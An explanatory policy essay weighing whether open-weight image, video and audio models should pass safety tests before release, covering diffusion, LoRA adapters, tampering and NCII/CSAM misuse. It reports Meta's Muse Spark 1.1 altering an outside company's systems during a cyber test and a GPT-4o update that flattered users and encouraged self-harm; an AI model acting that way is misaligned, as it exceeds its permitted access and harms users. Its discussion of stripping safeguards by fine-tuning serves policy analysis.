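# Should open-weight image, video and audio models have to meet minimum safety evaluation standards before release?

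## What open-weight multimodal models are and what a minimum standard could require

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A multimodal model takes in or produces images, video or audio, alone or together with text. Many models that are both have been released since August 2022, when the London company Stability AI published the image generator Stable Diffusion. People use them for illustration, film, advertising and research, and some use them to make sexual pictures of acquaintances or imitate a stranger's voice.

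Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether developers should have to test open-weight image, video and audio models for misuse, to some minimum standard, before publishing the weights. The timing matters because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can still repair or withdraw it after launch.

### Weights, and what a download allows

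A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, a program runs millions of examples through the network and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. The final weights are saved as a file. In *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), the German company Black Forest Labs announced an image generator of that name with 5.6 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the file is 11.2 gigabytes, and rounding each weight to one byte halves that. A compressed version runs on gaming graphics cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory and generates an image in under nine seconds on one mid-range card.

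Some open-weight models need far more hardware. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网 describes a reference set-up with four data-centre processors for an image generator that Nvidia published in November 2026 (*英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2*, 2026).

Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model offline, without an account, and can study, retrain or share it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) credit open release with wider research and less concentrated power, and point to independent safety work that became possible after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model. Firms that are not allowed to send data to outsiders also have a reason to prefer a model they can host themselves.

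"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source", since the training data and code may stay secret. Open-weight models can also come with conditions. Nvidia's licence for its image generator, for example, allows only non-commercial research and evaluation. The effect of such terms depends on the user. Companies with a reputation to protect do negotiate. According to the technology reporter 江 (2026), in *英伟达团队下场！国产视频模型开源，硅谷公司上门谈授权*, projects by Nvidia and others that build on an open Chinese video model involved licensing from its developer. For anonymous users, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, consider usage terms "effectively unenforceable".

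### Four kinds of model

Image generators turn a written prompt, often with reference pictures, into a new or edited picture. FLUX 3 Image Klein is a current example.

Video generators do the same for moving pictures, and newer ones add sound. MiniMax H3, which the Chinese company MiniMax released in August 2026, accepts text, images, video and audio and produces clips of up to 15 seconds with stereo sound, as 第一财经 reported in *通用视频模型MiniMax H3正式开源* (2026).

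Speech models read text aloud, and voice-cloning models use a short recording of a person to read it in that person's voice. Chatterbox, which Resemble AI released with open weights in 2025, needs a recording of only a few seconds.

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. Google's Gemma 3, also from 2025, can describe a photograph or read a form. Open-weight models of this kind are not far behind closed ones. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI reports a test of visual and spatial reasoning using 60 photographs of furniture assembly. Scores rose from 28% to 80% in the ten months to September 2026, and open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones.

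The categories overlap, and H3 already falls partly into two of them. A rule that named only "image models" would soon miss some models it should cover.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most open-weight image models in wide use are diffusion models, as Faisal notes in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* (2026). They start from random noise and remove it by degrees. (Nvidia's own model is an exception, and builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence.)

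Training consists of one exercise, repeated a great many times. The program takes a captioned picture *x* and a field of random noise *n* of the same size, and blends them:

*x_t* = (1 − *t*) · *x* + *t* · *n*

Here *t* runs from 0, the clean picture, to 1, pure noise. The network receives the blend, the value of *t* and the caption, and estimates *n* − *x*, the direction from the picture to the noise. The training program compares this estimate with the true value and adjusts the weights. Older diffusion models mix the picture and noise in other proportions and estimate the noise itself, but the principle is the same.

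To make a new picture, the software then goes through these steps:

1. A text encoder, itself a small language model, converts the prompt into numbers.
2. The program fills a canvas with random noise. In most models this canvas is a compressed version of the picture.
3. The network estimates the direction towards noise, given the prompt, and the program moves the canvas a short way in the opposite direction.
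4. The program repeats this until the noise is gone. Black Forest Labs gives timings for 50 steps with its base model and 16 with a faster version.
5. A decoder expands the canvas into pixels.

A video generator works on a whole stack of frames at once. The fast version of LTX-2.5, an open-weight video generator from Lightricks, needs only eight steps. In *Taking Trainium3 to the Track*, Corvoysier (2026) used it to make a ten-second clip with sound in 22 to 23 seconds on half of a large server.

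No step in this procedure checks whether the picture should be made. A developer who wants such a check has to add a safety filter, a separate program that blocks prohibited prompts before step 1 or prohibited pictures after step 5. The developer can instead change what the weights can produce. Training-data filtering removes a kind of content from the training data so that the model does not learn to produce it. Concept erasure, also called unlearning, alters the trained model so that it no longer produces a particular kind of content.

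### What fine-tuning and adapters change

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, using the same exercise described above. Because the network can already draw faces, fabric and light, it needs only a few examples to learn a new subject. Kamachee and colleagues describe DreamBooth, a method from September 2022 that ties a made-up word to a particular person using three to five photographs. A prompt containing that word then produces images of the person in any scene the model can draw.

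Full fine-tuning rewrites every weight and produces another file of many gigabytes. The cheaper route is an adapter, usually of a type called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights *W* alone and adds a correction:

*W′* = *W* + *B* · *A*

*B* is a tall, thin table of numbers and *A* is a short, wide one. For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million, a typical adapter might use a 4,096 × 16 table for *B* and a 16 × 4,096 table for *A*. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the original. The adapter is therefore a small file that anyone can share and load alongside the model. It may also work with later versions of the model. Lightricks' *LTX-2.5* model card advises users that most adapters trained on the previous version run unchanged on the new one.

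People share these files on distribution platforms, sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai that host models and adapters. Kamachee and colleagues cite Civitai's own figure of 446,000 adapters trained through the site in 2024. A model passes from its developer to a platform, then to modifiers who upload their own versions, and then to the users and app-makers who run them. Whoever writes a standard has to choose where in that chain it applies. Testing the developer's original file reveals little about an adapter that someone else uploads a month later.

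### What sets open release apart

Casper and colleagues discuss several properties that make the risks of open-weight models hard to manage. Four of these properties are directly relevant to testing before release.

Users can switch off the safety filters that come with open-weight models. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with a filter that blocked sexual images, but anyone who downloaded the model could easily disable the filter.

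Users can alter the weights of an open-weight model. Tampering is any change to a released model, such as fine-tuning, that removes safeguards or adds harmful abilities. Closed models have a weaker version of this problem, since clever prompts can get around their safeguards and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. Researchers still dispute how long training-data filtering and concept erasure can withstand deliberate attempts to undo them.

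Nobody can centrally monitor how people use an open-weight model on their own machines. The developer does not see their prompts and cannot suspend their access. Lightricks asks people for contact details before they download LTX-2.5. The company may therefore know who first downloaded a copy, but not what happened to it afterwards.

Developers cannot recall copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight text model, which had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Multimodal models spread at least as fast. 江 puts MiniMax H3 at more than 24 million downloads and over 300 public derivatives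 little more than three weeks after release. By then volunteers had adapted it to run on cheaper graphics cards and Apple computers.

The closed alternative in 2022 was DALL-E 2, which OpenAI launched four months before Stable Diffusion and kept behind its own interface. Kamachee and colleagues list the safeguards OpenAI reported, which included removing explicit images from the training data, bringing in outside testers, blocking explicit prompts and the names of celebrities, screening generated images, requiring users to register, suspending suspicious accounts and continuing to update the system. Researchers still later got the model to produce some explicit images. Most of these safeguards depend on the company controlling access to the model. If OpenAI had published the weights, only the data filtering and any changes it had made to the model because of testing would have remained in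 place.

Some developers sell access to a model through their own servers and also offer it for download. Black Forest Labs does this with FLUX 3 Image Klein, and it could refuse requests only on its own servers.

### Three strengths of minimum standard

A minimum standard is the least a developer must do before release. It can require the developer to publish what it tested, to run prescribed tests, or to withhold the weights unless the model meets a set threshold.

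Discussion of the harms of image models focuses mostly on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which here means sexual images or video of real people made with AI without their consent, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Testers can evaluate a model for these harms in two ways. In an input-output evaluation, they prompt the unmodified model and judge its outputs. In a tampering evaluation, they first modify the model as a misuser might, then measure what it can do.

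Suppose a company removes most explicit pictures from its training data, trains an image generator about the size of FLUX 3 Image Klein and ships it with a safety filter. The figures in this example are invented.

A duty to publish would require a company to report which misuse tests it ran, how it ran them and what it found. It might report, for example, that with the filter on, one prompt in 200 produced a sexual image of a named adult. A company that ran no misuse tests could comply by saying so. Even this duty would change current practice. The LTX-2.5 model card lists five limitations, including that the model may generate "inappropriate or offensive" content, but reports no misuse tests. LTX's documentation mentions a "more filtered training dataset", which could mean that sexual clips were removed or only blurry ones.

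Under a duty to carry out prescribed tests, someone other than the company chooses the tests. The company might have to run 1,000 set prompts with the filter off, because people who misuse the model will switch it off. Suppose 4% of the prompts produce a sexual image of a real adult. The company might then have to spend a day fine-tuning the model on a fixed set of lawful adult pictures and run the prompts again, which might raise the figure to 70%. It would have to file both figures, but it could publish the weights the next day even with these results.

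A threshold makes release depend on the evaluation result. With a limit of 5%, for example, the model passes if the rule counts only the input-output evaluation, but fails by a wide margin if it counts the tampering evaluation. If the model fails, the company must withhold the weights. It can filter the training data more strictly and retrain, try concept erasure, or offer the model only through its own servers.

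A standard must also specify the baseline for measuring risk. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If an existing open model reaches 68% after the same day of fine-tuning, the new one adds two percentage points and would pass a rule that capped the increase at five. The same model can therefore pass one threshold and fail another, so people who agree that there should be a threshold may still disagree about nearly every release.

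### Who could impose a standard, and the three positions

Developers can commit to a standard voluntarily. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. An industry body could write one test for all its members, but could not enforce it on companies that didn't join. A distribution platform could refuse to host models submitted without a test report, and could extend the rule to adapters so that it covered people who modify models as well as those who develop them. Only a state can force unwilling parties to comply, and only within its jurisdiction. Bengio and colleagues find that most risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements.

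Views on the question fall roughly into three camps. Supporters of a binding minimum want the law to require developers to run set misuse tests, and in some versions to pass them, before they publish a multimodal model's weights. Opponents of a special requirement don't want a model to face a testing duty because its weights are open, and would have the law pursue the abuse itself, whatever tool the abuser used. Supporters of voluntary testing want developers to test their models and publish the results as professional practice, without a legal condition on release.

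## The case for a binding minimum before release

Supporters of a binding minimum do not all worry about the same thing. Some have sexual images of children in mind, others cyberattacks or biological weapons. Assembled from their writings, the argument for a legal duty to test before publishing weights runs roughly like this:

1. Developers can foresee some of the misuse of an open-weight model when they decide to release it.
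2. Nobody can undo a release, so the last chance to act is before it.
3. Some precautions cost little compared with building the model.
4. Competition discourages developers from taking those precautions unless their rivals take them too.
5. Therefore the law should set a minimum that binds every developer.

The conclusion also depends on the moral claim that developers bear some responsibility for what strangers predictably do with their models. Supporters mostly take this claim for granted, but someone who thinks only the abuser is responsible could accept every other premise and still reject the law.

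### Misuse that a developer can foresee

A developer can foresee that someone will abuse a model without knowing who. People already abuse image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. Casper (2025) explained in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that offenders prefer these models because they run offline on the offender's own device, where there are few opportunities to moderate content. Casper also counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards.

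*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), voluntary guidance from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, describes a further problem with labelling generated media. A company that runs a model on its own servers can attach a watermark or a record of origin to every picture. Someone who runs the model at home can leave the label off, or fine-tune away a mark that the developer built into the weights. Platforms and fact-checkers then find it harder to tell a fake from a photograph.

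Abusers already have models to work with, so foreseeing that a new model will be abused doesn't show that it will increase abuse. Tse and colleagues respond that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even when each release looks acceptable on its own. If a rule let each new model produce prohibited images up to five percentage points more often than the worst model already available, ten releases could raise the rate from 10% to 60% without any developer breaking the rule.

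### A decision nobody can reverse

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Tse and colleagues point out that a developer who keeps the weights private, by contrast, can still publish them later.

A little notation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that a test finds a serious fault that the developer can fix. Let *H* be the harm the fault would do if nobody fixed it, and *r* the share of that harm that the developer could still prevent with a repair after launch. Testing before release, instead of waiting for trouble, then prevents on average

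*p* · (1 − *r*) · *H*

A company that runs its model on its own servers might achieve an *r* of 0.8. For copies that people have already downloaded, *r* is close to zero. The same test would then be worth about five times as much before an open release as before a closed one.

Whether it is worthwhile still depends on *p* and *H*, and there is some reason to doubt *p*. If a hobbyist can restore the fault with a day of fine-tuning, the developer has not really fixed it, and the only remedy left is to withhold the weights.

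Özcan and colleagues add that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. They are concerned with pathogens and automated cyberattacks. The case for acting early on image generators does not depend on this argument, because their misuse is already documented.

### Precautions a developer can afford

The best figure for the computing power that safeguards require comes from training-data filtering. Casper and colleagues cite 2025 work in which O'Brien and others filtered a text model's training data in several stages, using less than 1% of the computing power that went into training the model. The filter also removed many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues list scaling such filtering to other media as an open problem, so the 1% figure may not apply to video.

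Testing costs are harder to estimate, but at least one multimodal developer has paid them voluntarily. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines tested Inkling and Inkling-Small, two language models that also take images and audio as input, before publishing them. Its staff ran internal evaluations for dangerous knowledge and general misuse, including a set of harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, including Handshake AI, which looked at suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. The company also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested those versions for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

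So a developer can do this much and still publish. But Thinking Machines is a specialist AI company with a safety team, and a university group or small studio might struggle to hire four outside testers. Inkling also does not generate images, so its makers did not have to test what images it would produce after fine-tuning on photographs of a real person.

### Why developers might not test unaided

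A developer that tests its model has to pay for the tests and release later, while most of the harm from not testing falls on the people shown in fake pictures. How quickly people adopted MiniMax H3 gives some idea of how valuable a short head start could be.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe how OpenAI delayed its open-weight text model gpt-oss in 2025 for further safety testing. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, and released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. They may also have judged their models safe, but outsiders had to trust that judgment.

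*Beyond the Binary* contains a less convincing example. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 carried potentially high risks of helping with weapons, while an updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues treat this as one company withholding what another releases, though they concede that the benchmarks do not match Anthropic's risk measures. But Anthropic develops closed models and would presumably have kept the weights private whatever its tests found.

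The broadest evidence comes from the American research organisation RAND. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers and testers mostly rely on evaluation practices made for closed models, which leave out risks specific to open weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches to cover these risks, and check how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

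That is a poor record, but it does not show why developers fell short. RAND published the criteria in May 2026, after every model in the review had come out, so no developer could have been working towards them. Competition may explain part of the gap, but a lack of expertise or of any agreed test could explain it just as well. A government could address either of those problems by paying for shared tests, without requiring anyone to take them.

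Of the four premises, only the irreversibility of release is almost indisputable. How much abuse a release adds, what precautions cost, whether they still work after tampering and why developers skip them are questions of fact. The conclusion also assumes that a test before release can tell a more dangerous model from a less dangerous one, and that a government can enforce the rule on a developer in another country. Each of these points needs separate examination because the case could still hold if some were wrong, but not others. For instance, a lighter duty might still make sense if precautions turned out to be expensive, but the duty would seem to serve no purpose if tests could not measure the danger.

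### What the tests would involve

Tse and colleagues draw on the RAND paper and describe the tests in more detail. They argue that a developer should assess both the model it is about to publish and the range of models that other people could make from it. They distinguish four levels of attacker. Ordinary users rely on published tricks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can train adapters on a single machine. Professional teams can fine-tune the whole model, and well-resourced actors have money and computing power comparable to the original developer's. The levels interact because a professional team can remove the safeguards once and upload the result for everyone else to use.

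The developer would therefore simulate tampering before release, for example by fine-tuning the model, editing its weights directly or merging it with other models. Outside auditors would need full access to the weights, because prompting alone can underestimate the worst the model can do. The developer would also compare the results with what existing tools can do, to estimate how much risk the release would add. It would retest the affected parts after any material change to the training data, architecture, tool-use abilities or release plan.

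### Openness in proportion to demonstrated safety

Özcan and colleagues reject the choice between open and closed. They would let the evidence of safety decide how much access a developer gives, and they describe several levels without numbering them:

- Open access, which they think may remain appropriate for most systems.
- Downloads for verified users only, such as credentialed researchers. This is for frontier models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. Their precedents are medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which vet applicants and hold them to security rules.
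- Sandboxes, where researchers can experiment with a model without ever holding its weights.
- No release, for a model that a developer cannot release safely in any of these ways.

A risk assessment would determine where a model belongs by testing it against specific threat scenarios and comparing the results with thresholds that government AI safety institutes develop with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. The authors suggest borrowing the UK AI Security Institute's "safety case", a structured argument in which a developer states its exact claims about a model's safety and gives the evidence for them. Formal international standards would be the ideal basis, but the authors expect them to arrive too slowly.

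A model can also move towards openness later, since better watermarking or ways of tracing copies might justify opening one that is too risky today. However, Özcan and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, so two reasonable assessors could place the same model at different levels.

According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI has already released a model, GLM-5.3, in stages. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI did this voluntarily, and it would take a law to make unwilling developers do the same.

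### The argument for equal duties

In August 2026, the US government's voluntary safety review for AI models apparently left out open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that publishing the weights is a separate business decision and should not lighten a developer's duty to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants Congress to make the review permanent and mandatory, and to include open-weight models by name.

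The article's main example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During a cybersecurity test, a misconfiguration gave the model access to the internet, and the model altered an outside company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense to excuse version 1.2 from tests that version 1.1 had to go through just because more people will be able to run it.

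Equal duties would require more work from open-weight developers, who have to reach the same level of risk without monitoring users or suspending accounts. Tse and colleagues therefore treat an open-weight model as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

A common objection is that safety controls on open models are pointless because people can remove them, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, through fine-tuning or by training another model on the closed one's answers. This seems to overlook that a company that sells fine-tuning can still cut off a customer. Tse and colleagues give a more convincing reply, which is that if people are going to remove the safeguards, the model should be tested without them.

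### Where the proposals disagree

| | Models covered | Who tests | What follows a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Advanced general-purpose models | Developers, to standards that safety institutes and outside experts help to set | Restricted access, or no release |
| Tse and colleagues | General-purpose models at or near the frontier | Developers, with outside audits | Staged or restricted release for tolerable risks; suspension for unacceptable ones |
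| MacCarthy | All AI models, open or closed, foreign or domestic | Developers, under a mandatory government review | A ban, which hosting platforms and cloud companies would have to apply |

For image, video and audio models, the most important disagreement is over which models a rule should cover. Özcan and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both select models by general capability, because they worry mainly about weapons and cyberattacks. An image generator with a few billion weights is far less capable than the models they have in mind. It would probably face light duties or none, although offenders use this kind of model to make CSAM. A legislator who wanted to prevent sexual abuse imagery would have to define coverage by what a model can produce. MacCarthy's rule is broad enough to include image generators, but MacCarthy discusses only the risks of highly capable general-purpose models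 and does not specify what an image generator would have to pass.

The proposals differ in how much freedom they give developers to test their own models. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive evaluation and outside audit for releases that exceed the best closed models, and would let developers well below the frontier use a simplified evaluation. This keeps costs down for small developers, but it also leaves the makers of most image generators to evaluate their own models.

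The consequences of failing an evaluation also differ. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A model is green only if its risk remains broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. Yellow means a restricted or staged release, and red means the developer suspends release and evaluates again. The boundaries depend partly on how well society can absorb the harm, so the same model could be red one year and yellow a few years later. Shifting boundaries are sensible for risk management but awkward in a statute, because developers need to know the standard before they spend money on training.

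MacCarthy would have the government outlaw a model that fails its safety evaluation. MacCarthy argues that most people could then only get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that American law can reach both. The point about servers is weaker for image generators than for very large language models, because many image generators run on a gaming computer.

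### Whether a binding gate is a ban under another name

Opponents say that a mandatory safety standard would amount to a ban. Nobody can promise that safeguards will survive determined tampering, so if the law required a model to stay safe whatever anyone did to it, perhaps no capable open-weight model could pass.

Özcan and colleagues answer that the goal "is not to shut the door on openness". They expect most models to remain open and do not ask developers to withdraw existing ones. But they accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any level of access, and they call withholding those models responsible governance, even though most of the world would go without them. MacCarthy calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea", but thinks a mandatory review is ineffective unless the government bans the particular models that fail.

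The answer only partly succeeds. A verified download or a sandbox may suit a university laboratory, but neither makes a model open-weight. An animator who wants to adapt a video generator at home would see little difference between a sandbox and a closed model.

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both tested their models by fine-tuning them for harmful tasks and then published the weights, which suggests that a demanding test need not stop every release. But both companies judged their own results, and they assessed whether the model was more dangerous than those already available, not whether the modified version was safe in itself. Whether a required minimum would amount to a ban therefore depends largely on which of these standards the law adopts. A duty only to run the tests and publish the results would not block any release.

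The RAND review suggests that if a law had made all four of Paskov and colleagues' approaches a condition of release from 2025, it would have held back 36 of the 37 families until their developers did more. This would have delayed developers who could do the missing work affordably, and might have ended other developers' projects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate the worst a model could do under realistic tampering. Developers could still run the best available tests, but a legislator who wanted a pass mark would have to base it on a quantity that researchers cannot yet measure well.

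## The case against a special requirement for open weights

Most opponents of a special requirement accept that open weights can do harm. In July 2026 a group of technology companies conceded in a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they objected to prohibition and to "premature restrictions". According to *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by a supporter of open weights, more than 230 companies and organisations have signed the letter, and the dispute is mostly over when a risk justifies restricting a release.

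Many of the signatories stand to gain from open weights. Black Forest Labs and Resemble AI publish open-weight models, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that build them. Nvidia, as The State of AI points out, sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models than if they all rent from a few providers. Companies that sell access to closed models also have a stake, because they benefit when open ones face more scrutiny, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, says this could amount to regulatory capture, in which rules meant for safety end up protecting the largest companies.

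A critic can accept mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models and still oppose an extra requirement for open weights. In July 2026 Anthropic, which sells closed models, called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and denied that it wanted to ban open weights. Some critics object only to a threshold that can stop a release.

### What the US government concluded in 2024

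The American government took up the question in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. President Biden ordered the report in October 2023, and NTIA staff drew on 332 public comments and meetings with technical and policy experts.

NTIA recommended that the government not restrict the availability of weights "at this time". It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It wanted the government to collect evidence on specific risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and intervene if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. The evidence would include how long open models take to match a closed model's new ability, because a restriction works best before any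 open model has that ability.

In this report, which some people cite against testing, NTIA also recommended that the government set criteria for which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights, with the results made public as far as possible.

The report is also weak evidence against a requirement for image generators, because its advice against restrictions was mainly about large language models. The presidential order had limited the inquiry to models with at least tens of billions of weights, and when NTIA published the report in July 2024, no open image generator had more than 10 billion. (FLUX 3 Image Klein, at 5.6 billion, would still be too small.) NTIA looked at the smaller models anyway and concluded that open models added to the risk of CSAM and NCII beyond what closed models and older tools already posed, which favours the supporters of a requirement.

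In the same year, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, published in *Science*, that open models can promote competition, speed up innovation and distribute power. They also argued that a rule can burden open developers more than closed ones without mentioning either. For example, liability for what users do can weigh more heavily on open developers because they have no control over users. The article listed tensions for legislators to consider and did not reject regulation as such.

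The Trump administration has since moved further towards openness. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan encourages open-source and open-weight AI and recommends meetings to spread such models among small and medium-sized businesses, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. The review that MacCarthy criticises for exempting open-weight models came a year later. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cited three people familiar with the policy who said it would focus on the cybersecurity risks of top American models. An exempt model could still face review later if its abilities jumped, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Because the review is about cyberattacks, it would not have tested an image generator for NCII even without the exemption.

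### The benefits that a gate might cut off

The most familiar argument against a special requirement is that open weights let people do useful things they could not do with a closed model. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, by Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined whether this is true in scientific research. It reviewed about 550 papers that mention one of eight families of open language models. In 258 of them, researchers had used a model in a way that required its weights. For comparison, it also reviewed 137 papers whose researchers had used closed models.

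One paper sorted what researchers did with models into eight kinds of use. Five are possible only with the weights, including compressing a model, combining it with another, and training it further on general data. Two more, fine-tuning and examining a model's internal workings, mostly require the weights because companies allow only limited versions of them on closed models. The eighth, prompting, works on any model and was almost the only thing researchers did with closed ones. Closed models also make results harder to check, because nobody can repeat an experiment that used a model once the company retires it.

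Much safety research depends on this access. Outsiders cannot find out whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning unless they can fine-tune the model themselves.

Open weights also have benefits outside research, according to Bengio and colleagues. Training a leading general-purpose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, more than most of the world can afford, but people with far less money can adapt an existing open-weight model. They can fine-tune it for a minority language or for medical note-taking, and run it on their own devices so that sensitive data stays with them. More people can also look for flaws, although Bengio and colleagues add that this does not guarantee anyone will find them.

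The companies behind the Microsoft letter argue that if a few closed models underlie most products, each becomes a single point of failure and its owner can dictate terms. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. This is plausible for fake media, since people who build detectors need generated pictures to train them on. Anthropic doubts that the argument holds in biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence would take years.

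Open weights may do less to spread power than the letter implies. NTIA warned that they could create an appearance of competition while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) likewise denies that open-weight models are a panacea for democratisation or accountability.

Even if all these benefits are real, they come from having the weights, so they count against rules that keep weights private. Requiring tests first would delay release by some time. The Georgetown study includes one model that was released slowly, GPT-2. OpenAI published it in stages between February and November 2019 because it was worried about misuse, yet 49 of the 100 GPT-2 papers that Miller and colleagues reviewed required its weights. One example cannot show that delay is harmless, and another developer might abandon a release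 that OpenAI was able to postpone. The study also covers only language models, and Miller and colleagues selected papers to find out how researchers use weights, not how much research would be impossible without them.

Bengio and colleagues evidently consider the benefits of open weights compatible with testing before release. They write that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, including those that arise when someone fine-tunes away the protections. Casper and colleagues go further and argue that effective tools against the risks would help preserve the benefits by preventing a backlash against open models.

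### Holding users and distributors responsible

A second argument is that the law has to deal with some of the risk after release, through the people who make and spread harmful material. Ben Brooks, who leads public policy at Black Forest Labs, makes this argument in *Open Models, Measurable Safeguards*, an interview with Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm has invested in Black Forest Labs, so both have a financial interest. Brooks argues that whether a picture does harm often depends on who made it, why, and where they posted it, which a model can't detect. He says safeguards inside the model can reduce misuse, but someone with enough data, computing power and skill can start to undo them, so some risk will always remain.

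Brooks therefore argues that governments should look for gaps in existing law before they regulate models, and restrict access only as a last resort. US law had a large gap until 2025, when the country introduced federal criminal liability for NCII.

In early 2024, fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread online, and New Hampshire voters received calls imitating President Biden's voice that discouraged them from voting. According to NTIA, the people responsible used closed models in both cases. A testing requirement for open weights would have prevented neither incident, whereas a law against the conduct applies whichever tool is used. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) quotes Nvidia making the same point, that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems". The marginal risk of open models, meaning how much they add to the total, is a separate question.

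The argument works better for some harms than for others. A fake political speech has to reach an audience before it can mislead anyone, and some researchers cited by NTIA think disinformation campaigns are limited by distribution rather than production. That would make platforms a sensible place to intervene. Synthetic CSAM is different, because in many countries making it is a crime even if the offender never shares it. An offender who works offline may never use a platform that could report them. This approach also relies on platforms' safety teams and the police, and NTIA found that the volume of generated material can overwhelm both.

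Brooks, a developer's head of policy, doesn't apply the argument to these harms either. In the interview with a16z, Brooks says that some risks need little context to recognise, including synthetic NCII and CSAM, the two kinds of abuse that dominate this debate. Brooks wants developers to reduce these risks in the model itself as well as downstream.

Governments can require developers to test models and also prosecute people who abuse them, just as they require crash tests for cars and prosecute dangerous drivers. The argument is a good reason not to hold developers liable for everything that strangers do with a model, particularly since Bengio and colleagues observe that it is unclear who should answer for a model that someone else has modified. But a developer can run a test and publish the result without becoming liable for an abuser's crime.

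### What compliance costs a small developer

Many compliance costs are the same for large and small developers. Suppose the required tests cost €200,000 (an invented figure). That would add 0.2% to the costs of a company that spent €100 million on training, but it would triple the costs of a university group that spent €100,000, and the group may decide not to publish its model.

Legal work adds to the burden on smaller companies. Black Forest Labs has about four lawyers. In the a16z interview, Brooks counts about 1,800 US state and federal bills on AI in 2026, plus 700 pages of the EU's AI Act and 100 pages of codes of practice. A large company can give each of these to a specialist. NTIA similarly listed the cost to smaller companies among the drawbacks of the monitoring it recommended.

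Brooks also argues that thresholds treat open developers unfairly. A company with a closed model can meet a limit on harmful outputs by running filters on its own servers, whereas an open developer has to meet it with the weights alone. Supporters of a binding minimum would answer that this difference is the reason for the rule, since abusers can run open weights without those filters.

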